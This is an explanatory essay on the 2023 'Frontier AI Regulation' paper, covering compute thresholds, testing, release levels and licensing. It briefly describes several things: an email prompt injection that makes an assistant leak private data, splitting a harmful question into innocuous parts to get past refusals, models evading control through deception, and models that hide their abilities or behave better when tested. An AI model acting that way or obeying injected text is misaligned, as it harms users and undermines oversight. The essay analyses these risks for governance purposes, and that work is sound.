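All 24 listed authors contributed ideas or work, which could mean writing, research, detailed feedback on a draft or taking part in a workshop on one. A note on the first page credits six of them with setting the paper's direction. Jade Leung and Cullen O'Keefe worked for OpenAI, and Joslyn Barnhart worked for Google DeepMind. The other three were Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group in Oxford; Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia and the Brookings Institution; and Jess Whittlestone of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience. Yonadav Shavit, who gave Harvard as his affiliation, worked on the paper as an independent contractor for OpenAI. Company staff therefore had more influence on the text than a count of affiliations suggests.

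The paper carries a disclaimer of endorsement, so it cannot be treated as OpenAI's or Google DeepMind's policy. Its 24 authors also disagreed about some of the basics, including how to define frontier AI. One of them, Sara Hooker of the research lab Cohere For AI, published a critique of compute thresholds a year later.

### Three problems with powerful models

Many existing and proposed AI rules cover uses in risky settings, such as policing and critical infrastructure. Anderljung and colleagues thought these rules useful but insufficient, because three problems arise from the models themselves.

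"Frontier AI Regulation: Managing Emerging Risks to Public Safety" called one problem the unexpected capabilities problem, meaning that a developer may not know what its own model can do. Users discovered, for example, that language models solve more problems when asked to reason step by step, so a test that left out this prompt would have underestimated the models. Customers can also add capabilities by fine-tuning a model (training it further on specialised data) or connecting it to tools such as a search engine.

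Developers can predict fairly well how a larger model's average error will fall, but some skills, such as answering questions in Farsi, have appeared suddenly as models grew. Some researchers call these jumps a "mirage" created by the way testers score answers. If a test gives credit only for a perfect result, steady improvement at each step of a task can produce a sudden jump in the score. On a ten-step task, a model that gets each step right half the time will succeed about once in a thousand attempts. At 90 per cent per step it will succeed 35 per cent of the time, and at 99 per cent it will succeed 90 per cent of the time.

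Anderljung and colleagues replied that a perfect result is often what matters, as with a self-driving car that must not crash, and that nobody knows in advance which smoother measure would predict it. This is a fair answer for a regulator worried about weapons, but better forecasting would still weaken the case for imposing duties before anyone has tested the model.

The deployment safety problem is that developers cannot reliably prevent misuse. In one of the paper's examples, an attacker sends an email that looks harmless to the recipient, but the recipient's AI assistant treats part of the text as an instruction to send out their private data. Blocking harmful requests is also difficult, because a company's copywriter and a propagandist may ask a model for much the same thing.

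The proliferation problem is that dangerous models may spread quickly. In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMa, a language model whose weights researchers could apply to use. Within a week people had posted the weights on several websites, against Meta's terms. Companies can also reproduce a rival's work without stealing it. About seven months after OpenAI announced GPT-3, DeepMind built a model that outperformed it. The paper warns that its examples are not necessarily typical.

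The problems make each other worse. If a developer overlooks a dangerous ability, its safeguards will not cover it, and criminals may have the model before anyone notices. LLaMa did not appear to have a dangerous ability, so the case for regulation depends on a forecast that the next models might, and on a judgement that waiting for proof would be worse than burdening some harmless models.

### Why the definition says "could"

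In full, a frontier AI model is a highly capable foundation model that "could possess dangerous capabilities sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety". By severe, Anderljung and colleagues meant significant physical harm or the disruption of key functions of society on a global scale, through misuse or accident. They suggested four kinds of capability that might qualify:

- letting a non-expert design and make new biological or chemical weapons;
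- producing and spreading highly persuasive disinformation, tailored to each person, with little instruction;
- carrying out cyberattacks of unprecedented and catastrophic power; and
- evading human control through deception.

*Frontier AI Regulation* proposed regulating models that "could" have dangerous capabilities, because some of the duties it proposed would begin before training, too early for anyone to prove a danger. It counted an ability as dangerous only if the model significantly added to what people could do without it. A model that repeats easily found instructions for a weapon is not dangerous in this sense.

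The definition leaves out narrow models, even very dangerous ones. In one experiment, researchers used a drug-discovery system to search for the most toxic molecules it could find, and it generated more than 40,000, including known chemical weapons. Anderljung and colleagues preferred to leave such systems to more targeted laws. People who build a narrow system to find poisons intend the harm or can at least foresee it, so they are easier to hold liable. A foundation model that someone could fine-tune for the same purpose would still count as frontier AI.

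This division works only if the targeted laws exist, and the paper called for urgent changes where they did not. *Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026, leaves open whether audits should also cover particularly dangerous narrow systems.

### The alternative some authors preferred

Some of the paper's 24 authors wanted to define frontier AI development as work that aims to produce new and broad capabilities, whether or not anyone expects them to be dangerous. A regulator might apply this definition to any model trained with more compute than the systems already in use. This would avoid the main difficulty with the paper's own definition, which requires the regulator to assess a model's danger before deciding whether the rules apply.

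The weakness is that the rule would apply to a record-breaking model but not to the models just behind it. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, three months after xAI released Grok-3. Epoch AI speculatively estimates that Claude Opus 4 was trained with 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, about a third of Grok-3's total. If the regulator had compared models at release, the rule would not have covered Claude Opus 4, although Anthropic was one of the leading laboratories.

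The companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a 2024 summit in Seoul used wording closer to this alternative. They covered general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models", which includes close rivals of the leading models. According to *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026), frontier AI still has no agreed definition, and some people dismiss the term as hype.

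### What a legal definition would need

Anderljung and colleagues wanted a legal definition that covered only models there was good reason to think dangerous, and that let developers know before training whether a planned model would be covered. They therefore suggested basing the definition on how the developer would build the model, including its data, algorithms and compute, instead of on how the finished model performed.

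*Frontier AI Regulation* also lists general requirements for any legal definition. A definition should not cover too much or too little, and it should be precise, understandable to non-experts, easy to apply, and flexible enough to survive technical change. Some of these requirements conflict. For example, a FLOP threshold is precise and easy to apply but inflexible, while "sufficiently dangerous" is flexible but hard to apply.

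Someone would also have to decide which capabilities were dangerous enough to regulate. An expert regulator could maintain and revise a list, but might keep adding to it until the rules overburdened developers. Legislators could restrain the regulator by telling it to weigh the likely scale and probability of harm, although these would be difficult and contentious to estimate.

Even "foundation model" is hard to define, because the definition depends on how broad the training data is. A huge collection of web pages is clearly broad and weather records are clearly narrow, but plenty of data falls in between. A regulator could instead list types of model, or behaviours such as answering questions competently on many subjects. Anderljung and colleagues found none of these approaches fully satisfying.

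### A fixed threshold of 10^26 FLOP

The simplest option was to treat any foundation model trained with more than a set amount of compute as potentially dangerous. Altman and Microsoft had also suggested starting from compute, but neither gave a figure. Anderljung and colleagues gave 10^26 FLOP as an example but did not firmly recommend it.

A training compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP is simple and objective, and developers would know before training whether a model would cross it, since they plan their training runs carefully for technical and financial reasons. It would also exempt poorer companies. At 2023 prices, 10^26 FLOP cost roughly $100 million in compute alone, and a developer that can spend that much can probably afford to test its model.

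The paper also suggested a blanket exemption for models below, "say", 10^26 FLOP, so that academics and small companies would not have to wonder whether the law covered them. An exemption needs a more accurate threshold than a rule that only helps regulators decide where to look first, because nobody would have a duty to check models that were wrongly exempted.

### How the threshold ages

The compute that developers save through better algorithms compounds from year to year. If algorithms improve by a factor g each year, a threshold of T FLOP is equivalent after n years to:

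T ÷ g^n

If algorithms improve threefold a year, a developer needs 27 times less compute after three years, so 10^26 FLOP in mid-2023 corresponds to about 3.7 × 10^24 in mid-2026. At a sixfold rate, the developer needs 216 times less, and the equivalent is about 4.6 × 10^23.

| Date | Threefold improvement a year | Sixfold improvement a year |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2023 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| Mid-2024 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 |
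| Mid-2025 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| Mid-2026 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 |

It takes about 33 weeks to run 10^26 FLOP on 10,000 chips that each perform 500 trillion useful operations a second. The 2026 equivalent takes less than nine days at the threefold rate and about 26 hours at the sixfold rate. At 2023 chip prices, the compute cost falls from roughly $100 million to $3.7 million at the threefold rate and $460,000 at the sixfold rate.

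A threshold fixed at 10^26 FLOP would therefore exempt increasingly capable models each year. If 10^26 was the right threshold in 2023, a developer could by now train an equally worrying model with less compute than OpenAI used for GPT-4. This calculation assumes that training efficiency improves at a steady rate, and it does not establish whether the original threshold was right.

The falling cost also matters because Anderljung and colleagues relied partly on highly capable models remaining expensive, since a regulator can supervise a handful of companies. They thought that if millions of people could afford to build such models, governments might do better to regulate how people used them and to protect against dangerous uses.

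### A threshold that falls over time

The paper proposed lowering the threshold by formula so that it would not become outdated. The regulator would track how new models performed on standard benchmarks, estimate how much more efficient algorithms had become, and lower the threshold to match. US law already adjusts many sums of money for inflation in a similar way, using a consumer price index.

If the threshold fell automatically as algorithms became more efficient, the law would keep pace without a new vote each time, and companies could see how it would change. But this would require benchmarks that measured the right thing and remained difficult. Developers might also train their models to do well on those benchmarks, which would make algorithms look more efficient than they were and push the threshold too low.

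A falling compute threshold would also cover many more developers. In May 2025 Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that had probably used more than 10^23 FLOP. A threshold of 4.6 × 10^23 a year later might therefore have covered many models, including some from the small and academic developers that the paper aimed to exempt.

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, saw reasons to lower or raise the compute threshold. More efficient algorithms are a reason to lower it. Regulators should raise it if they learn that models just above it pose little risk, or if cheaper computing brings in too many companies with modest resources. Another reason to raise it is that society may become better at defending itself.

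Whether the threshold for regulation should rise or fall over time depends on its purpose. A government that wants to catch any model that could help someone make a pathogen should lower the threshold as such models become cheaper to build. If it wants to watch the few most advanced laboratories, it should raise the threshold as they advance. The paper's definition fits the first purpose, but its aim of sparing small developers fits the second.

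According to KPMG (2026), California's law gives the state's Department of Technology a role in updating definitions every year. Officials can consider more than benchmark scores, but their conclusions are harder for developers to predict than a formula's results.

### Comparing new models with safe ones

A regulator could also apply the rules only to planned models expected to be more capable than any that tests have shown not to be dangerous.

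This would update quickly, because each new model that passed would raise the threshold for regulation. Regulators would also exempt more models as they learned which were harmless, so a good safety record would reduce the burden on everyone.

It is hard to know which model will perform better. Suppose model A has passed its tests after training with 8 × 10^25 FLOP. A rival plans model B with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, less data and a new algorithm that is three times as efficient. B's compute would be equivalent to 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP at A's efficiency. The regulator could see this only if the rival disclosed its algorithm, which may be its most valuable secret, and someone at the agency understood it.

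The unexpected capabilities problem also weakens the comparison. If it is nearly impossible to test a foundation model for everything it can do, as Anderljung and colleagues argued, regulators can't be sure that the reference model is safe. If they wrongly judged it safe, they would also exempt every weaker model.

### Further training of open models

Any compute threshold also leaves a gap when one company further trains another's model. Suppose the threshold is 10^26 FLOP, and a developer trains a model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP and publishes the weights. The developer is under the threshold and has no obligations to the regulator. If another company then trains the model with a further 2 × 10^25 FLOP, the total reaches 1.1 × 10^26, but that company supplied less than a fifth of the compute, and the original weights are already public.

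Anderljung and colleagues suggested minimal requirements for publishing models trained with 10 or 100 times less compute than the threshold. With a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, the requirements would start at 10^25 or 10^24 FLOP. This would address the problem before the weights were public, but it would impose duties on open-source developers whose own models the regulator considered safe.

Later laws count the extra training instead. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026), California and New York use the same compute threshold and count compute from fine-tuning and other modifications as well as from the initial training. The EU's AI Act also counts compute used to enhance a model before its release.

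Heim and Koessler opposed counting the compute used for fine-tuning. They found that fine-tuning usually used about 1 per cent as much compute as the main training run, and rarely more than 14 per cent, so counting it would make little difference. Many companies may also fine-tune the same model, so measuring each version would be impractical.

But the same paper reports that improvements made after the main run can help a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. A model that used 5 × 10^25 FLOP might then perform like one that had used 2.5 × 10^26 or more, while its official total barely changed. Only tests of the improved model will reveal this. The 1 per cent figure is also dated. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for good answers, as increasingly important compared with the main run.

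### How many models exceed 10^26 FLOP?

In February 2025, *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* still reported no known model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. That same month, xAI released Grok-3, the first model that Epoch AI estimated to have passed that threshold.

Public estimates now identify only a few models above the 10^26 FLOP threshold. By mid-2025, Epoch AI's list had figures above it for two models, Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4, but no figure for several other leading models, such as OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. An Epoch AI summary still displayed in September 2026 lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

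The true number is almost certainly higher, because developers disclose less than they used to. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that the most capable systems were also the least transparent. The available totals are therefore projections that researchers made in 2025:

- Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with scenarios ranging from about 10 to 80.
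- *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gave a median of 24 by the end of 2026, with a range of 12 to 38.

The best estimate for late 2026 is two to three dozen models. Epoch AI counted a model and its later versions as one if they came from the same main training run, so a regulator that counted each version separately would have more to oversee.

The number of models above the threshold could soon become difficult to manage. Epoch AI's median projection for 2030 is 235 models, and even its conservative projection is 61. Epoch concluded that regulators would have to either oversee many models or raise the threshold. Raising it would keep the list short but exempt models much more capable than those the 2023 paper warned about.

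### What later research says about compute thresholds

Heim and Koessler give the most detailed defence, arguing that training compute is the best available first filter. It is known early and easy to calculate, and a cloud company can check it without seeing the developer's secrets. They accept that risk estimates and capability tests indicate danger better but are harder to carry out.

They wanted regulators to use the threshold to decide which models to examine, and then test results to decide what safeguards each model needed. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) similarly calls compute a "very imperfect proxy" for risk but a useful first filter. Heim's support is not wholly independent, because he works in the same field as Anderljung and his 2023 co-authors and was at the same centre as Anderljung.

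Another argument for a compute rule is cost. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), only a few companies could carry out frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year, so the rule would not affect the rest of the industry. This is true of the very largest runs, but a fixed threshold would cover more companies each year.

Hooker, the co-author who became a critic, made a stronger objection in 2024. According to *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), she argued that the relationship between compute and risk is unstable, that more compute does not always mean more risk, and that thresholds don't account for what happens when people use a model. Heim and Koessler replied that her paper lacked nuance about the purpose of thresholds and misrepresented the laws that used them.

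Training compute is related to benchmark performance, but only roughly. Epoch AI can estimate a language model's training compute from its benchmark scores with an average error of about 2.2 times. An error of that size can put a model on the wrong side of a legal threshold. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B used about 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, below the EU's threshold of 10^25, but its scores suggested 1.5 × 10^25, above it. Among the largest models, Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that evaluators did not find Grok 4, which used a record amount of training data, markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5.

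Since 2024, the most serious challenge to training-compute thresholds has come from the compute a model uses after training. A model can produce better answers if it reasons for longer or tries a problem many times and chooses the best attempt. Ansari suggests that an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10^24 in a model that uses these methods. The second model would be a hundred times below a 10^26 FLOP threshold. Anyone with enough money to run it could get the ability, and no training threshold would identify them.

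Ansari still considers training thresholds necessary as a first check but not sufficient, which is close to Heim and Koessler's view. The law firm Cravath (2026), however, warns that more efficient designs might make FLOP-based definitions unsustainable. Heim and Koessler suggest combining compute with tests, to catch the most capable models, or with the number of users, to catch the most widely used. The second suggestion resembles the threshold Marcus proposed to the Senate.

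Each of these rules also depends on developers reporting honest figures. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), existing compute rules rely on developers' own reports, and no government has an independent technical means of checking those reports or finding undeclared training runs.

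## What duties did the multi-lab paper propose, and how would they be enforced?

Anderljung and 23 colleagues wanted developers of frontier AI models to keep regulators informed, test their models for dangerous abilities, let outside experts check the results, and limit each model's release according to its risk. Governments could encourage developers to do this voluntarily, punish those that didn't, or make them get a licence first. The group did not think the models of 2023 justified licences yet.

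### What regulators would know

Anderljung and colleagues described four ways for regulators to learn what developers are doing:

- Regulators could set up a scheme in which companies voluntarily disclose information about their models and how they build them.
- Governments could make such disclosures compulsory and require regular reports. US securities law, for example, makes companies disclose financial information every quarter and every year.
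- Regulators could audit companies against established safety and risk-management frameworks, or have outside auditors do it.
- The law could protect whistleblowers who give safety-critical information to the authorities.

*Frontier AI Regulation* called for "registration and reporting requirements" in its abstract and covered reporting in some detail, but it never described a register. It did not specify whether developers would register themselves or each of their models, when they would have to do so, or what they would have to declare. Its discussion of licences came closest, with a comparison to US laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens and have to register with the government. Microsoft's blueprint was more concrete on this point, since it at least proposed that developers give notice before a large training run.

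Legislators could fill the gap fairly easily. A register entry might give the developer's name, planned compute, datacentre and start date, which the developer knows before training begins.

The reports would cover development, finished models and applications. Applications would be the hardest to report on, because a developer that sells access to its model may not know what its customers have built. Developers might also have to report serious accidents.

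A regulator that held details of the most powerful models would attract thieves, as Altman had warned the Senate in June. Anderljung and colleagues suggested that it have strong information security and let only a small number of staff see the information, under a clear classification policy. They also suggested that it collect only what it clearly needed and set rules for how long to keep it. For example, it could record that a developer had passed a security inspection without keeping the inspector's list of weak points.

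These precautions can make later investigations harder. If a model turns out to be dangerous two years after release, investigators may want training records that the regulator never collected or has already deleted. The developer would probably have to keep these records, and the law would have to specify for how long.

In 2023 most of the available information about AI models came from outside groups rather than governments, but the paper did not treat those groups as a substitute for a regulator. Stanford HAI has since found that the most capable systems are the least transparent, which makes the voluntary scheme look even less promising.

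### Four minimum safety standards

Developers would first test safety practices with academics and civil society groups. Successful practices could become national and international standards, and eventually law. Anderljung and colleagues wanted ethics and safety experts, AI researchers, academics and consumer representatives to help write the standards. Governments could help by funding research on testing, lending computing power to academics, and asking for evidence of safety when they bought high-stakes AI systems.

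The paper proposed four standards as a minimum:

1. The developer assesses the model's risks thoroughly, including its dangerous capabilities and how well people can control it.
2. Outside experts examine the model independently.
3. The developer follows a set procedure that links the assessed risk to how it may release the model.
4. The developer watches for new information after release and responds to it.

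The developer would test the model for dangerous capabilities, such as designing a new biochemical weapon or persuading someone to commit a crime, both during training and immediately afterwards. Training can take several months, and developers commonly save a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, partway through. Testing these copies could reveal a dangerous ability before the developer made it stronger or somebody stole the model.

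Controllability is how reliably a model does what its user or developer intends. Testers could measure how often it makes things up, whether it refuses harmful requests, and whether it still refuses when users try to trick it. They should also look for signs that the model is deceiving them about its abilities. Some researchers try to study a model's internal workings directly, which might show, for example, that it tracks what a user believes and adjusts its claims to match, even when its answers look harmless. These methods were still at the research stage in 2023, as the paper said.

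A risk assessment would also take account of society's defences. If companies that make DNA to order screened every request for dangerous sequences, a model that could design a pathogen would pose less risk, because its user would find it harder to obtain the DNA.

The outside experts would need enough skill, time, money and access to the model. They would test a version nearly the same as the one customers would use, and the developer would publish their findings or send them to a regulator. Anderljung and colleagues warned that a shallow audit could give people false confidence. They did not explain who would choose and pay the auditors, a question Altman had also left open at the Senate hearing.

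"Frontier AI Regulation: Managing Emerging Risks to Public Safety" cited a survey in which 98 per cent of 51 experts agreed that leading laboratories should assess risks before release, and the same share supported outside audits and red-teaming. These ideas were uncontroversial among the people asked, but experts could support an audit without agreeing on what a model must do to pass it.

### How risk would determine release

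Developers would assign each model one of four risk levels, which would determine how they could release it. The table's examples all involve biology, and the last two describe capabilities well beyond any the paper attributed to models of the time.

| Assessed risk | Example | What the developer would do |
|---|---|---|
| No severe risk | A chatbot that answers primary-school biology questions and some secondary-school ones | Release it with no extra restrictions under frontier AI rules. Other laws would still apply. |
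| No severe risk found, but significant uncertainty | An assistant that reads and summarises scientific literature as well as a person but has no new insights | Restrict the transfer of its weights to high-risk parties and monitor it carefully. |
| Some severe risks, but some safe uses | An assistant that helps to create vaccines but, without safeguards, could predict which pathogens would escape them | Release it only with strong safeguards, such as identity checks, limits on fine-tuning and bans on certain uses. |
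| Severe risks that safeguards cannot reliably reduce | An assistant that can design a pathogen capable of causing a pandemic like COVID-19 and order its manufacture without help | Do not release it. Protect it from theft and consider deleting it. |

The paper gave 12 months as an example of how long to monitor a model whose risks were uncertain. If no clear evidence of severe risk emerged by then, the model could move to the lowest level. That result is reassuring only if people have been trying to find problems, since a model with few users might pass because nobody tested its limits. Many developers also replace their models within about a year, so a model could be out of use before anyone finished assessing it.

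The most important decision is whether a dangerous model's safeguards are good enough for it to be released. The vaccine assistant might refuse to discuss how pathogens evade immunity, but give a tester the same information when the question is split into ten harmless-looking parts. If the developer can't fix this, the model should not be released. Anderljung and colleagues thought that nobody yet knew how to prevent misuse reliably, so a strict regulator might keep many useful models off the market, while a lenient one might accept safeguards that fail within days.

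*Frontier AI Regulation* called for fair and rigorous procedures but did not specify whether the developer or the regulator would choose the level. A developer has a commercial reason to choose a low one. Under a licensing system, the regulator would presumably at least have to agree to the choice.

### Checks after release

Because users can find new abilities in a model after its release, the paper suggested that developers repeat a lighter version of the risk assessment regularly, "e.g., every 3 months", and before any large update. Developers would also collect incident reports and, if a model's risk level had changed, promptly change its safeguards to match.

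Three months between assessments is a long time if someone finds a dangerous technique the day after one. An earlier review would depend on incident reports, and people who discover such techniques don't always report them.

The developer would also need to be able to withdraw a model quickly. Since it cannot recall weights that people have downloaded, Anderljung and colleagues advised against publishing them until doing so seemed safe enough. They also noted that some customers might depend on a model so heavily that withdrawing it suddenly would be dangerous, and advised avoiding such uses unless robust measures were in place.

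### Stricter duties for frontier models

The four standards would suit many foundation models. For frontier models, the paper listed further practices that were still at an early stage in 2023. Developers would use the best available security and alignment techniques and set up internal audits. Before a large training run, they would train small versions of the model to predict what the full version could do. If the results were worrying, they could test more often during the run or delay its start.

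Developers would also avoid large jumps in capability from one model to the next. A standard could limit the next model's compute to some multiple of that used for the largest model known to be safe, adjusted for better algorithms:

maximum FLOP = (FLOP of the largest safe model × multiplier) ÷ gain in algorithmic efficiency

If the largest safe model used 10^26 FLOP, the multiplier is 3, and algorithms have since become twice as efficient, the next model could use up to 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP. Anderljung and colleagues did not suggest a multiplier.

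This limit resembles the cap on yearly growth that OpenAI's founders suggested in May, but it has no fixed timetable. A developer could take several steps in a year if it showed each time that its latest model was safe, so the limit's effectiveness depends on the quality of the tests.

### Voluntary certification

Governments could set up a voluntary scheme in which outside bodies certify that a developer meets the standards. This would not stop a reckless developer, but it would train auditors and test the standards before anyone had to follow them. The EU has used standards in a related way for product safety since the 1980s. The law sets a general requirement, for example that a product must be "sufficiently robust", and technical standards explain how to meet it.

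Anderljung and colleagues thought voluntary schemes would probably be insufficient for frontier AI, and probably even for the leading models of 2023. In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) gave three reasons not to rely on companies to regulate themselves. Competition pushes developers to spend too little on safety. The harm from an accident may fall on other people and exceed what the developer can pay. And democratic governments should have a say in a technology that could change society so much.

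The first two reasons apply to many industries that governments already regulate, such as chemicals. The third is a stronger claim, because it would justify government involvement even if every developer were careful. Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung also worked on the 2023 paper, so their later work is not independent support for it.

### A supervisory authority

The next step would be to make the standards compulsory and have a supervisory authority enforce them. Anderljung and colleagues discussed several powers:

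- **Investigation.** The authority could demand information, inspect a company's premises and require audits.
- **Publicity.** It could publish the names of companies that broke the rules and describe what they did. Financial regulators in the United States and the EU do this in cases such as insider trading.
- **Fines.** It could impose large financial penalties.
- **Exclusion.** In the worst cases, it could stop a company from selling its models. It could also revoke a licence if the law required one.

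The paper's example of conduct serious enough for exclusion was a company that repeatedly releases models that help cybercriminals cause billions of dollars in damage, breaks the mandatory standards and ignores repeated orders from the regulator. Financial law also has harsher penalties, including prison for some kinds of fraud, and US regulators can bar people from running publicly traded companies.

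A company meets that description only after its customers have suffered billions of dollars in damage. To prevent catastrophes, an authority would have to act earlier, perhaps by ordering a developer to suspend a model while it investigated.

Fines may not deter the richest companies. *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), from the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the power of large technology companies, argued that these firms often treat fines as a planned annual cost. A drug company has a stronger reason to obey, because it cannot sell a product without the regulator's approval.

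If a model earned its developer $10 million a day, a $50 million fine would cost five days of revenue, while a three-month delay in approval would cost about $900 million. The threat of delay would give the developer a much stronger reason to test properly. But delay would also punish a careful developer whose application the agency was slow to read.

To keep developers from escaping the rules by moving abroad, Anderljung and colleagues suggested applying them to any model that people in the country could use, wherever its developer was based. Most companies would rather comply than lose American or European customers. The threat of losing customers would have little effect on a developer that published its weights online and had no business in the country.

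### Deployment licences and development licences

The paper considered two kinds of licence, and a government could require either or both.

A developer would get and keep a deployment licence by showing that it met the safety standards. Anderljung and colleagues compared this with the rules for medicines, which a company can sell only after proper testing.

For a development licence, the company might have to show that it could protect the model from theft, that it kept a register of safety incidents, and that it assessed the risks before each new training run. The paper gave four reasons why a deployment licence might not be enough:

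- Someone could steal or leak a model before its release.
- Developers often use a model internally, or ask paid workers to test it, long before they release it, which blurs the line between development and deployment.
- A developer may never release a model widely. It might use the model to invent products and sell those instead.
- A regulator that oversaw development would learn about new models sooner and could update its rules faster.

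A system that licensed only deployment would have a large gap, because a company could use a powerful unreleased model every day to write software or design drugs without needing the regulator's permission.

Few industries need approval at the development stage, but the paper gave two examples. In the United States, an experimental aircraft needs a special certificate and can fly only under special restrictions. The Federal Select Agent Program requires most people who possess, use or transfer certain dangerous germs and toxins to register with the government, follow handling rules, undergo security checks and accept inspections.

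Germs are a better comparison than experimental aircraft, because the main concern with both germs and AI models is that something dangerous will escape or fall into the wrong hands. An experimental aircraft mostly endangers its crew and the people below. But the government keeps a list of the germs and toxins it considers dangerous, so a laboratory knows whether the rules apply to it, while a developer halfway through training may not know whether its model belongs on such a list.

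Either licence could apply to an activity, such as releasing one model, or to the whole company, a choice the paper mentioned only in a footnote. A regulator that licensed companies could inspect a developer's security once and then let it carry out many training runs. Licensing each run would give the regulator more control, but a developer might have to wait for permission several times a year. The paper cautioned against burdening new companies too heavily and suggested that governments could help smaller ones with the cost of compliance.

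### When would a licence be justified?

Anderljung and colleagues would license only the riskiest AI activities, where there was evidence of possible large-scale harm and other forms of regulation seemed inadequate. They thought licensing the systems of 2023 could burden developers out of proportion to the risk. If later models posed severe enough risks to public safety, governments might have to regulate their development as they do other high-risk industries.

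This is a more cautious position than the one Altman and Microsoft took that May. Altman also said that licences were for future models, but he asked for a licensing agency straight away. The paper called for governments to develop standards, tests and expert staff first. It warned that hasty rules could become outdated and hard to change, and might even slow AI safety research.

*Frontier AI Regulation* defines frontier AI to include models that "could" be dangerous, but its case for licences requires evidence of potential harm. A worrying result in a developer's own tests might be enough. If a government waited for clear proof of a dangerous ability, the model might already be on the market. The paper does not say who would decide when to require licences, or how much evidence they would need.

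The paper took no position on whether a new or existing agency should enforce the rules, though it called the question "very important". Microsoft and Altman had both asked for a new agency. The paper warned that a corrupt or authoritarian government could abuse its power to block AI models, and asked what checks could prevent this, but proposed none. It also warned that regulation could strengthen established companies and that the industry might come to dominate its regulator.

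### How drug approval works

The paper's comparison with medicines was popular. Gary Marcus had asked the Senate for a review process like that of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and *Certified Safe* (2024) cited the FDA and the Federal Aviation Administration as regulators that had used approval successfully. The definition of approval in *Certified Safe* includes cases where a company needs permission to develop a product.

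Two Harvard researchers, Carpenter and Ezell (2024), examined the comparison more closely in *An FDA for AI?* They used "approval regulation" to mean a system in which the regulator requires a company to test its product, then uses the results to decide whether the company may go ahead. Either the testing requirement or the approval decision can exist without the other. In 2023, for example, President Biden ordered developers of some AI models to report test results to the government but did not require them to wait for approval.

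A new drug goes through these steps:

1. The company tests the drug on animals.
2. It gets the regulator's permission to test the drug on people.
3. It gives the drug to people without the disease to check for basic harm, then to patients to see whether it is safe and works. The regulator follows the trials as they happen.
4. The company submits a huge file of evidence, and the regulator approves or rejects the drug.
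5. After approval, the regulator can require more trials, collect reports of side effects, change the label or withdraw the drug.

The paper treated medicines as an example of deployment licensing, but drug companies also need permission earlier, to test a drug on people before they can sell it. An AI regulator could similarly let a developer train a model freely but require permission before employees or paid workers used it. That would address the worry about early use inside the company but do less about theft, since someone could steal the model during training.

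According to Carpenter and Ezell, drug regulation works partly because a company needs the regulator's approval repeatedly. Its newest drugs earn the most money, so even a rich company wants the regulator to trust it. AI companies also depend on a stream of new products, so the same incentive would probably affect them.

### Where the drug comparison breaks down

A drug's molecule stays the same after approval, but Carpenter and Ezell point out that an AI model may change when customers fine-tune it or build it into other software. The regulator would have to decide which changes created a new product that needed new tests. Evidence would also be harder to combine. Doctors can add up side effects across thousands of patients taking the same drug, but the regulator may learn little about one version of a model from a report about another.

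Thieves might copy a model even after it is rejected, whereas a rejected drug in a warehouse endangers no one. This risk strengthens the paper's case for development licences, or at least for security rules that apply before release.

Many other institutions also support drug regulation. Doctors prescribe the drugs, and insurers usually refuse to pay for unapproved ones, so a company would struggle to sell a secret product. Carpenter and Ezell found few similar institutions for AI. Cloud companies might help by noticing large training runs, but this would become harder if better algorithms let many small laboratories build powerful models. US banks, which regulators watch even more closely, have had more than 60,000 government examiners.

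The paper's plan to reassess AI models every three months may be hard to enforce, because even a mature regulator struggles to follow up after approval. The FDA approved a group of new drugs in 2008 on the understanding that their makers would do 85 further studies. Five years later, the companies had fulfilled only 26 of those commitments, or 31 per cent. An AI developer might likewise put off reassessments once its model was on sale, unless it risked losing its licence.

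### Can tests support a licensing decision?

Anderljung and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that methods for testing frontier models were immature. Testers mostly chose a behaviour they did not want and tried various ways to provoke it. Anderljung and colleagues wrote that tests should become more standardised, cheaper and safer to run, and less dependent on the tester's judgement. Above all, tests should give strong evidence of whether a model had a dangerous ability. A year later, Schuett and colleagues still thought the field was "far from a rigorous science of evaluations".

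Carpenter and Ezell saw the weakness of the tests as perhaps the greatest obstacle to an FDA for AI. Drug regulators have known for decades that new medicines can damage the liver, and they can measure this damage and estimate how often it will happen. But nobody can list everything that might go wrong with AI or say how likely each harm is, and testers mostly look for dangers they have already imagined. Carpenter and Ezell compared this with the official stress tests on US housing finance before the 2008 crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

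Large samples help less with AI than with drugs. Suppose testers try 3,000 times to get a dangerous answer from a model and fail every time. If each attempt had a probability p of succeeding, the chance of 3,000 failures in a row would be:

(1 − p)^3000

This is about 5 per cent when p is 0.001. The testers can therefore be fairly confident that fewer than one attempt in 1,000 would succeed. But if users later made a million similar attempts, up to 1,000 might still work.

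The calculation also assumes that users will ask the same kinds of questions as the testers. The equivalent assumption roughly holds in drug trials, because the patients in a trial resemble later patients. But criminals look for wording that works and can share it. Testers may also get misleading results if the model saw the test questions during training or behaves better when tested.

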